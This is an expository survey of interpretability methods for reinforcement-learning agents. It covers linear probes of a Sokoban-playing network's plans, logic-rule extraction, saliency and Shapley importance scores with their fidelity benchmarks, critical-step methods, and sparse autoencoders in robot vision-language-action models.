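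The same procedure can reject a guess. The agent might instead have stored a list of actions such as "left, left, up, right". Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead. These probes read a layer's entire memory and had 64 times as many weights, but they only slightly outperformed their baseline. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent doesn't plan with such lists, although the result rules out only lists that a linear probe can read.

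### Plans that change before the first move

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes that mostly connect boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop from tick to tick. Often several grew at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In one level, the first route involved pushing a box down a corridor, which would have shut the agent out of the space it needed for later pushes. Within a few ticks, a longer route that worked replaced it.

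These are selected examples, but the average trend agrees with them. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 rollouts, the macro F1 of its decoded plans rose over the 15 extra ticks, meaning the plans better predicted what the agent would later do.

They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks the entrance to a corridor with another box at its far end. If the agent searches backward from that box, it should need more time when the corridor is longer. The agent solved at least half the levels with corridors of length 2 without any thinking steps, but needed three steps to solve at least half of those with corridors of length 14.

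### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the decoded plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them. A probe has one weight vector for each answer, and they added this vector to the network's memory of a square:

new memory = old memory + probe vector for the desired answer

They designed 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Normally the agent takes the short option. They added the NEVER vector along the short option and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size:

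| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors redirected the agent's path about 30 percent of the time, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some of them must have worked very often. This may be because almost any disturbance along the short path can make the agent avoid it. The clearest evidence is for box routes in layer 3, where the trained probes succeeded about 20 times as often as random vectors.

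The interventions also show that the layer where a concept is easiest to decode isn't necessarily the one where interventions work most often. Box pushes were easiest to decode from layer 2, but interventions on layer 3 succeeded more often. Layers 1 and 3 had the same F1 of 0.87, but interventions succeeded 56.2 percent of the time on layer 1 and 80.6 percent on layer 3.

Interventions could also improve the agent's play. Without thinking steps, the agent solved none of another 200 levels with blockable corridors. Adding the right direction vectors let it solve levels it otherwise failed, so the intervention could substitute for thinking steps.

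### Following the plan through training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and trained new probes on each copy. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy solved when given five thinking steps. Probe performance and the number of additional levels solved rose together, so the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time as its plans became readable to the probes.

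This alone is weak evidence, because many things improve together early in training. No probe can predict the future of an agent that still moves erratically, so F1 should rise as behaviour becomes more regular, even if no plan has formed. For a more specific comparison, Bush and colleagues measured how much each copy's decoded plan improved between the first and fifteenth tick of thinking time. The copies whose plans improved during those ticks were also the ones that solved more levels with the extra time.

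### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another DRC network at the same time and used a stricter test. They used difficult standard levels, rather than hand-made ones with an alternative route ready, and tried to change individual moves. In the table, "best case" means that any of the three other directions counted as a success unless it pushed the box into an obvious dead end.

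| Probe | F1 | Average success | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box has a slightly higher F1 than the one for the agent's direction, but interventions with it work less often. The agent-direction results are also far below the 90 to 99 percent that Bush and colleagues obtained. Much of this gap is probably due to the difference in levels, because their agent only had to walk along one of two open paths, while in ordinary play the agent's moves depend largely on which box it is pushing.

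Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step costs reward. This appears to be an emergent strategy for gaining computing time before an irreversible push. Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about 75 percent of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.

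The probes support this explanation less strongly. The decoded plan's F1 rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and by 0.60 at comparable times outside them. But plans had more room to improve at the start of a circle, where their F1 was 51 percent, compared with 68 percent outside circles.

### From a readable plan to a mechanism

A probe can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in the weights. Their DRC network has 96 channels, each a map with one number per square. They inspected every channel and identified 59 "path channels" that hold the plan. In one kind of path channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box to the right from there.

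They traced the construction of a route in four stages:

1. The network activates a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Small, repeated patterns of weights extend these activations one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing a dead end.
4. If two directions compete at a square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker.

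Several interventions support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", two competing routes both remained active. Making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Erasing the path channels' memory of earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, lowered it by 41.3 percent.

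The mechanism helps settle whether the agent evaluates its plans. The 2024 study reported, with low confidence, no sign that the network compares the values of several plans. The later analysis found that routes do compete, but their activations don't reflect the reward lost on a longer route. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes found a "predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence is clear for the agent's moves, where changing the channels directly worked 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for the probe. It is less clear for boxes, where the figures were 86.3 and 82.5 percent and the error ranges overlap. The main findings held in four other networks trained from different random starts,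 but 21 of the 96 channels still have no clear meaning.

### A probe needs a guess

The rules of Sokoban suggest to researchers what a plan would consist of, but researchers have no similar guide for a running robot. A failed probe can mean that the network lacks the concept, that the network stores it in a form a linear probe can't read, or that the researchers chose the wrong concept. A successful probe doesn't show what else the network represents.

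A recent experiment shows that confirming a strategy depends heavily on the first guess about what it is. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it planned, without telling them what Bush and colleagues, including Chung, had found. In Station, a setting where several AI agents run experiments and read each other's papers, the teams recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings. They did better at probing than at interventions, and they missed the Sokoban agent's bidirectional search.

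Other research systems recovered only 6 to 19 percent of the findings. Du and Chung attribute this partly to unsuitable probing targets chosen early on, which limited all the later work. The language models' training data may have included the original paper, but the less successful systems used the same models, so memorization alone doesn't explain the difference.

A probe can mislead even when its target is well chosen. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that probes of language models predicted which animal a model would name in its next sentence, with an F1 near 0.6 for two models. But after intervening on the activations, the researchers thought it unlikely that the models were planning the animal in advance.

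Watching behaviour can suggest better guesses, as it did with pacing. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) both analyses agents' paths and decisions and decodes their internal states in ForageWorld, a simulated environment with predators and food that runs out. It reports planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents that have no explicit world model.

### Learning rules from behaviour

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues take a different approach in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. They record which action a policy takes in each state and use a program called ILASP to find the shortest set of logical rules that fits the records. People supply the predicates, which are the statements that the rules can use, such as "a vehicle is crossing". One rule learned from a warehouse robot was:

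go forward if the robot carries nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north

Veronese and colleagues then compute four scores from the rules. The activation rate measures how often the rules give the action that the policy actually took:

activation rate = (times the policy took the action and the rules gave it) / (times the policy took the action)

If a car brakes 50 times and the rules predict braking in 40 of those cases, the rate for braking is 0.8. Veronese and colleagues say the rate shows both the relevance and the precision of rules, but the formula measures only recall. A rule that predicted braking in every state would score a perfect 1, no matter how often the car accelerated.

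Feature coverage is the share of conditions, across all rules, that use a given predicate. For example, the rules "brake if a vehicle is close and crossing" and "accelerate if the nearest vehicle is far" together contain three conditions, so "crossing" has a coverage of one third. Each condition counts equally, however often its rule applies.

The two distances compare rule sets. Syntactic distance compares the conditions written for the same action:

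syntactic distance = 1 − (rules in both sets) / (different rules in either set)

If each set has two rules for braking and they share one, there are three different rules and the distance is 0.67. Semantic distance compares the actions that the rules give in the same state:

semantic distance = 1 − (actions given by both sets) / (actions given by either set)

If one set gives only "brake" and the other gives "brake" or "hold speed", the distance in that state is 0.5. The overall score is the average of these distances over many states. If neither set gives an action, the fraction is zero divided by zero.

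One rule set might brake when the nearest vehicle is within 10 metres and otherwise accelerate, while another does the same at 11 metres. The two sets share no rules, so their syntactic distance is 1. They act differently only when the nearest vehicle is between 10 and 11 metres away, and if that happens in 3 of 100 states, their semantic distance is 0.03. The mirror-image pendulum policies have equal returns, but in the hanging position one outputs "left" and the other "right", so their semantic distance there is 1.

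The choice of states matters as much for semantic distance as it does for fidelity. One car might brake for close vehicles and another for crossing vehicles. If the close vehicles in the recordings are exactly the crossing ones, the cars earn the same return and their semantic distance is 0. But if a close vehicle stopped to wait, only the first car would brake.

### A crossroads, a warehouse and an adversary

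In the intersection task, a car must cross a junction among other vehicles by slowing down, holding its speed or accelerating. The activation rate was high for slowing down and accelerating but lower for holding speed, which the car does in many different situations. Distance to other vehicles and whether they were crossing had the highest feature coverage, while sharing a lane hardly mattered. Veronese and colleagues also used two distances to compare the rules from each stage of training with the final ones. Both distances fell slowly, the semantic distance more steadily.

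In the warehouse task, two robots cooperate to deliver requested shelves. The activation rate rose from about 8 percent early in training to almost 30 percent, and levelled off before the return did. Most of the increase came from loading shelves, while the rates for moving and turning stayed nearly constant. The semantic distance between the two robots fell for every action except turning right, but the syntactic distance did not fall significantly. The robots apparently came to act more alike, even though ILASP described them with different rules.

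Feature coverage for the warehouse showed that requested shelves became more important, especially for loading. As a check, Veronese and colleagues scrambled the values in one predicate at a time, such as by changing "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying another shelf". The activation rate fell most when they scrambled what the robot carried or where the requested shelves were. Scrambling the other robot's position had the least effect, which suggests that the rules could omit it.

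In the adversary task, two defenders know which of two landmarks is the goal and try to stay near it while keeping an opponent away. Both defenders trained for the same objective, but their rules differed in meaning almost as much as a defender's rules differed from the opponent's. Veronese and colleagues suggest that each defender learned to cover a different landmark, a division of labour that cannot be seen in the return.

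Rules can also be tested in new settings. In larger or harder warehouses, activation rates generally fell, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high. In the adversary task, changing the distance between landmarks made less difference. Veronese and colleagues propose reusing the rules that generalize best when training agents for harder versions of a task.

### Rules that depend on the vocabulary

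The low activation rates make these comparisons hard to interpret. Even at its best, the warehouse rule set matched the robots' actions less than a third of the time. Two poor descriptions may differ because the policies differ, or because ILASP happened to learn different rules. Learning rules twice from separate rollouts of the same policy would show how much distance arises by chance. Without that control, the gap between the two defenders is only suggestive. The same doubt applies to the changes in distance after the return had levelled off, which Veronese and colleagues interpret as continued refinement of the policies.

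The predicates may also create patterns that look like properties of the policy. Veronese and colleagues explain the low rates for movement in the warehouse by noting that movements can replace one another, as three left turns make a right turn. But their predicates don't include the direction the robot is facing. If "north" and "east" are compass directions, no rule can reliably determine when the robot should turn or go forward. Loading depends much less on direction, so the missing predicate could produce the same difference between actions.

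Adding predicates would help only if people knew which ones were missing, and probes have the same problem. Veronese and colleagues call their metrics objective and user-independent. Anyone can recompute them from the same rules, but those rules depend on the vocabulary that users supplied.

Different computations can produce the same behaviour, so a better fit wouldn't show that the network computes its actions from these rules. The rules also describe only single moments, and Veronese and colleagues list sequences of events as future work. In Sokoban, rules learned from the board alone could describe where the agent walks in circles, but explaining why would require a predicate such as "the plan is unfinished", which describes the network's memory.

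## Do importance scores show what drives an action?

Probes and learned rules both depend on people choosing the right concepts in advance. Importance scores involve less guesswork because they start from the policy's inputs, giving each pixel or state variable a number for its effect on the action. Other versions score each moment of a rollout. But "effect" can mean different things, as even a controller with two input variables can show.

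Suppose a pendulum controller reads the angle θ and the angular velocity ω and applies the torque

u = −3θ − 1ω

Raising the angle θ by 0.01 changes the torque by 0.03, while the same change to the velocity ω changes it by 0.01. The angle is therefore three times as important as the velocity in every state, if importance is measured by sensitivity. But in the state θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.8, the angle contributes −0.3 to the torque of −1.1 and the velocity contributes −0.8, so the velocity is more than twice as important when measured by contribution.

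Both answers are correct. Sensitivity measures how much a small sensor error would change the torque, and contribution measures how much of the present torque comes from each input. Sensitivity also depends on units. If the controller reads the angle in degrees instead of radians, the coefficient shrinks from 3 to 0.052, and the torque becomes more sensitive to velocity than to angle, although the controller behaves the same.

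### Saliency maps and Shapley values

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its importance. Gradient maps measure sensitivity, or how fast the output changes with each pixel. Perturbation maps show how much the policy's output changes when a small region is blurred or covered. Saulières describes a variant, SARFA, that gives a high score only to regions that affect the chosen action specifically. He notes that researchers still need to work out which kind of perturbation suits which task.

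Scoring inputs by removing them one at a time fails when two inputs are redundant. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the example of a car that reads road signs. At the first junction, the sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles. If the car turns right when it sees either the arrow or the distance, and otherwise picks a direction at random, then hiding only one of them changes nothing, so both would get a score of zero.

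Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by revealing the inputs one after another and averaging over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, C is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, and v(C) is the probability of the action when the policy receives only the inputs in C. With no inputs, the car turns right with probability 0.5. The first input added raises this to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so its score is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25.

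Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four conditions: they add up to the total change, inputs with identical effects get equal scores, inputs with no effect get zero, and the scores for a mixture of two policies are the same mixture of their scores. The number of input sets to evaluate doubles with each added input. LunarLander, with 8 input variables, has 256 sets. A game with 520 variables has too many to evaluate, so researchers approximate the scores.

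### Fidelity scores for importance

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, built a benchmark to compare methods that produce importance scores, which they call explainers. Four of its metrics measure fidelity. Unlike the action agreement used for distilled policies, they test whether the inputs that an explainer ranks highest really affect the output:

- AIM(k) = share of states where the action stays the same after masking the k most important inputs
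- AUM(k) = the same share after masking the k least important inputs
- PGI(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ adds small random noise to the k most important inputs
- PGU(k) = the same average with noise on the k least important inputs

Masking replaces a value with zero, and f is the policy's output. A good explainer has low AIM and PGU and high AUM and PGI. Xiong and colleagues combine the results for all values of k by taking the area under the curve.

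These metrics can disagree because masking mostly tests how much an input contributes to the action, while small noise tests how sensitive the action is to that input. For the linear controller at θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.8, masking the velocity changes the torque by 0.8 and masking the angle changes it by only 0.3, so an explainer that ranks the velocity first scores better under masking. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the torque by an average of 0.24 when applied to the angle and 0.08 when applied to the velocity, so an explainer that ranks the angle first scores better on PGI.

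The fifth metric, relative input stability (RIS), measures how much an explanation e changes when the input x changes slightly:

RIS = max over nearby x′ of ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / ‖(x − x′)/x‖

A small constant keeps the denominator above zero, and lower values are better. For the linear controller, the sensitivities are always 3 and 1, so their RIS is 0. The contributions grow in proportion to the inputs, so their RIS is 1. Both explanations are correct, but the sensitivities score as more stable. An explainer that always gave the wrong answer "angle 1, velocity 3" would also score 0.

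### Which explainers scored best?

Xiong and colleagues tested seven explainers on four games with named input variables. Their own, TabularSHAP, distils the policy into an ensemble of decision trees and computes Shapley values for the trees. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP approximate Shapley values from the network itself, and integrated gradients (IG) adds up gradients on a path from a baseline input to the actual one. TabularLIME explains individual decisions without looking inside the model. The last two are SARFA and ordinary perturbation saliency. The results for CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, were:

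| Explainer | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
| IG | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
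| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

Comparing the paired metrics shows whether an explainer beats a random ranking, which the benchmark does not include as a baseline. Reversing an explainer's ranking swaps its AIM with its AUM and its PGI with its PGU, so a random ranking should get about the same value on both metrics of a pair. By this standard, TabularSHAP is excellent under masking but worse than random under noise, where the inputs it ranks as important matter less than those it ranks as unimportant. TabularLIME shows the opposite pattern.

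Across all four games, TabularSHAP had the best result in 7 of 8 comparisons on AIM and AUM, while TabularLIME had the best in 4 of 8 on PGI and PGU. The rank correlation between the AIM and PGI rankings was 0.00 in the basketball game Dunk City Dynasty, 0.38 in LunarLander, and 0.21 in both CartPole and Flappy Bird. None of these reaches the value of about 0.79 needed for significance at the 5 percent level with seven explainers. To pick the best explainer from these results, a reader must first choose between masking (AIM and AUM) and noise (PGI and PGU).

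Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's middling PGI and PGU results to imprecise perturbations. An explanation at least as plausible is that TabularSHAP measures contribution while the two metrics measure sensitivity, since the gradient-based explainers did well under noise in CartPole. Xiong and colleagues also suggest that TabularLIME does well on PGI because both perturb inputs with respect to the same action. If so, a high PGI score partly reflects how similar the explainer is to the metric.

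SARFA and perturbation saliency were worse than random under noise in three of the four games. Blurring removes detail from an image, but it has no obvious meaning for a list containing a position, a speed and an angle. The scoring also put these two methods at a disadvantage. For explainers that give negative values, Xiong and colleagues ranked inputs by both raw value and absolute value, then kept the better result. SARFA and perturbation saliency give only positive values, so only one ranking was possible.

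On images, DeepSHAP had the best AIM and PGU in both Breakout and Pong. The Pong results are of little use for judging the explainers, though, because AUM was between 0.148 and 0.169 for all five that Xiong and colleagues tested, and a random choice among the game's six actions would match the original about 17 percent of the time. Blacking out even the supposedly unimportant pixels apparently reduced the network's agreement with its original actions to about chance level. DeepSHAP was also the most stable explainer in three of the six games.

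### Testing the stories told about saliency maps

These metrics test whether a saliency map marks the right inputs, but researchers usually also want the map to explain the agent's strategy. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers to see how often such explanations had been tested. Eleven of the papers made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers interpreted the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

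Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the state of an Atari game in ways that still produced a possible game screen. In Breakout, players use a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and good agents often open a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps are bright at the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored them, the bright area did not reliably follow the tunnel.

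The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. In the first, the displayed score was highly salient. Freezing it, counting it down or setting it to random values reduced the agent's return by very different amounts but hardly changed the score's saliency. In the second, moving enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04, although they had seemed to become more salient as they came closer.

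Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an "exploratory tool", useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. The general explanation that people drew from the maps failed the Breakout test, but this does not show that the maps were wrong. A network may treat a tunnel on the left differently from one on the right, in which case the map should change. The study used agents trained with only one algorithm, A2C.

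One case in the benchmark paper follows this advice. A bot in a fighting game kept repeating an attack before a special move, and TabularSHAP gave most of the weight to an input that marked the move as unavailable. Engineers checked the program and found a bug that set this input wrongly after each attack. The bot learned the sequence once they fixed the bug, which confirmed the suspicion raised by the scores.

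More recent work builds the test into the method. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average it over 50 images, and track the result through training. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN or the related algorithm QR-DQN ended with about 60 percent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 percent for A2C and PPO agents.

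If the saliency reflects what the agents use, changing the colour of the bricks should hurt the first two algorithms most. Beylier and colleagues measured the relative change in return:

Δr = (return with new colours − normal return) / normal return

Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, meaning they failed almost completely, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the wall and score display had no measurable effect on any of the four, so the failures weren't a response to colour changes in general. The experiment tested ten agents per algorithm, and the differences in saliency reappeared with three other saliency methods. However, it compared only four algorithms, which differ in more than their reliance on bricks.

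They also trained agents on a version of Pong with a second ball. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the ball with more saliency. Some agents still played the second ball although it had never earned them a reward, and their saliency on that ball had been a sign of this habit.

A third experiment, with a simulated muscle-driven arm that presses coloured buttons, is less convincing. The agents relied more on joint sensing than on vision, perhaps because they had memorised where the buttons were. New agents trained with moving buttons had more saliency on the buttons, as expected, but they also scored much worse, averaging −4.5 against the original agents' 76.4. Testing the original agents with moved buttons would check for memorisation more directly.

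Since 2019, the best practice has moved from interpreting a few frames to predicting what will make an agent fail and then testing that prediction. A correct prediction about bricks doesn't verify the rest of the map, and there is still no independent record of what these networks compute, as Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Masking can create observations that no pendulum could produce. With the rod at rest at θ = 0.5, masking the cosine turns the observation (0.878, 0.479, 0) into (0, 0.479, 0), and no angle has this sine and cosine. The network still returns a torque, but nothing in training determined what it should be. The masked value can also be a valid reading. A velocity of zero means that the rod is still, not that its velocity is unknown.

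Research on image models has the same difficulty. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, cites evidence that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort fidelity scores, and notes that results depend on which replacement is used. Recolouring the bricks in Breakout also gives the agent unfamiliar input, but the game is still playable.

Shapley values also need a rule for unknown inputs, and the two common rules can give different answers. Suppose the car now follows only the arrow. In the recorded trips it meets two signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles". One rule fills in a hidden input with values drawn from all recorded states, regardless of the visible inputs. This gives the arrow a score of 0.5 and the distance 0, which correctly describes what the car uses. But it requires asking what the car would do at a sign saying "right, 2 miles", which doesn't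 exist.

The other rule uses only recorded states that match the visible inputs. In those states, a sign that reads "10 miles" always has an arrow pointing right, so both inputs get 0.25, even though the car ignores the distance. Beechey and colleagues prefer this rule because it never puts the policy in an impossible state. The first rule is better for an engineer who wants to know whether a broken distance display would matter, provided that the policy's outputs for impossible signs are meaningful. The matching rule is also hard to apply to robots, because it requires estimating which input values occur together. Beechey and colleagues give the formulas for continuous actions, with a pendulum's torque as their example, but leave the calculation to future work.

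### From one action to the whole rollout

An input can determine an action without affecting the return. At the car's first junction, the routes to the left and right are equally long. The arrow determines which way the car turns, but its Shapley value for the return is 0. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected return is 9 if the car sees the arrow and 4 if it guesses, so the arrow's Shapley value for the return is 5. *XRL-Bench*'s fidelity metrics measure only effects on the next action, so they can't distinguish these cases. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) introduced scores for an agent's performance, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats behaviour and return as separate things to explain.

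The pendulum shows how the same one-step effect can lead to opposite results. The controller u = −3θ − 1ω is too weak to hold the rod described at the start. Near upright, gravity adds about 15θ to the bracket in the equation of motion, while the controller's response to the angle subtracts only 9θ. A small lean therefore grows, eventually doubling about every ten steps. With u = −6θ − 1ω, the response to the angle outweighs gravity's effect, and the lean dies away.

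Misreading the velocity by 0.1 for one step changes the torque by 0.1 under both controllers, so every one-step score is the same for the two errors. But the rod eventually falls under the weak controller and recovers under the strong one. The effect of an error also depends on how long it lasts. Near upright, one missing velocity reading barely affects the strong controller, but if the reading is permanently missing, the rod swings back and forth around upright and never settles.

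### Scoring moments instead of inputs

Importance scores for moments avoid part of this problem because they measure the return. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network that decides at each step whether the agent acts normally or takes a random action. It must randomise at least a set share of the steps while keeping the return as close as possible to the original. The steps it leaves alone are the critical ones. In Pong, these are the steps when the ball approaches the agent's paddle, since the agent can do almost anything while the ball flies towards the opponent. Across ten tasks, including the pendulum, randomising the other steps changed the return by an average of 5.17 percent.

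To test the scores, researchers find the window of l consecutive steps with the highest average importance in a rollout of L steps. They let the agent play up to the window, force random actions inside it, and then let the agent finish. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, give the formula:

fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

Here d is the average change in return and d_max is the largest possible change. If 20 random steps out of 200 lower the return by half of d_max, the score with natural logarithms is log 0.5 − log 0.1 = 1.61. A score of 0 means the loss is only in proportion to the window's length.

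StateMask had the highest fidelity in all ten tasks, ahead of three earlier methods. One of these, LazyMDP, measures importance by the gap between the expected returns of the best action and the average action, which is closely related to VIPER's weights. Cheng and colleagues also attacked agents during the 10 percent of steps that each method ranked as most critical. The win rate in Pong fell by 84.9 percentage points with StateMask and by 63.0 with the next-best method. In Connect 4, the drops were closer, at 35.4 and 33.3 points.

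A method can score above 0 without finding moments that matter more than others. If 20 random actions in a row always topple a balanced pole, every 20-step window in a 200-step rollout scores −log 0.1 = 2.30. The test therefore needs randomly chosen windows as a baseline.

*RICE* includes such a baseline, but uses critical moments to improve an agent by restarting its training from them. In HalfCheetah, this raised the return from 2,024 to 2,139, but restarting from random moments raised it to 2,132. Across four simulated robot tasks, random moments gave 86 to 94 percent of the improvement that critical moments gave. In a driving task, they gave only about a fifth. The reward there rose from 10.3 before the extra training to 11.7 with random moments and 17.0 with critical ones. One likely reason is that a steady gait repeats the same few movements, while a drive may depend on a few decisions.

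*MAGIC-MASK* (2025), a method for groups of agents, also disturbs critical steps and measures the lost reward, but it uses "fidelity" to mean how similarly agents behave when they share masked states.

Importance scores for individual time steps can also miss steps that matter. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may overlook a helpful and a harmful step in the same rollout if their effects on the return cancel out. According to the survey by Cheng and colleagues, methods that learn importance from recorded rollouts can't reliably score states missing from the recordings. For a robot, the missing states may include the emergencies that engineers most want to understand.

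## Do features inside large robot models keep one meaning?

Wang and colleagues designed their neuron scores for small layers, mostly of 4 to 10 neurons, but a layer in a vision-language-action (VLA) model has thousands. A VLA model starts as a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text from the internet, and then learns to control robots by imitating recorded demonstrations. Developers usually fine-tune it afterwards, continuing its training on a smaller set of demonstrations for particular tasks or a particular robot.

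Two VLA models, OpenVLA and π0.5, appear in most of the research. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and outputs each action as a sequence of symbols, much as a language model outputs words. π0.5 has a vision-language backbone and a smaller action expert that computes the robot's movements from the backbone's activations. Both models split their input into tokens, such as patches of a camera image or pieces of the instruction. Every layer produces one activation vector per token. In π0.5's backbone, each vector has 2,048 numbers.

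Fine-tuned VLA models can succeed in more than 90 percent of standard tests but fail almost completely when the scene changes. They may have memorised their demonstrations instead of learning skills that carry over. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this inside the network.

### Superposition

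Single neurons are a poor starting point because a network can represent more quantities than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three things. It can give each its own direction:

- gripper closing: (1, 0)
- arm descending: (−0.5, 0.87)
- bowl in hand: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron is at 1 when only the gripper is closing and at −0.5 when only one of the other two is true, so it responds to all three. The second neuron responds to two of them. Each of the three has a clear direction, but neither neuron represents just one. This arrangement works only if few quantities are present at once. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel out and the layer looks the same as when none is present.

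### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions from recorded activations, without labels. It learns a large set of directions u₁, u₂ and so on, called features, and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, which an encoder computes from x, and b is a constant vector. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, train their SAEs to minimise

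loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many features. In the two-neuron example, suppose the gripper is closing with strength 2, so x = (2, 0). The activations (2, 0, 0) rebuild x exactly, but so do (3, 1, 1), because the three directions add up to zero. The second term is 2λ for (2, 0, 0) and 5λ for (3, 1, 1), so training favours the correct description. Swann and colleagues instead use TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

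Researchers can compute three scores for an SAE offline, without running the robot:

- variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the average activation vector
- number of active features = the average count of non-zero aᵢ per vector
- share of features ever active = the fraction that are non-zero at least once in the data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tends to reconstruct activations less accurately when it uses fewer features per vector. For one set of OpenVLA activations, Ahmed and colleagues' SAE used about 50 of its 16,384 features per vector and explained 80.5 percent of the variance on the frames used for fitting, and 77.7 percent when objects started in new positions. When they aimed for 50 active features on π0.5 in simulation, the SAE did worse than predicting the average vector in four of six cases, so they had to allow more active features.

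The third score tends to fall as the number of features grows, so Swann and colleagues used only 2,048. That equals the number of neurons in π0.5's backbone layers and is half the number in OpenVLA's. Using so few avoids unused features, but if a layer represents more quantities than it has neurons, as in superposition, there aren't enough features to give each quantity its own. With only two features for the three quantities in the example above, at least one feature would have to mix them.

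None of these scores measures whether a feature means anything, and none guarantees that the reconstruction preserves the policy's behaviour. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes an SAE that explained over 95 percent of the variance but whose reconstruction did not preserve that behaviour.

### General and memorised features

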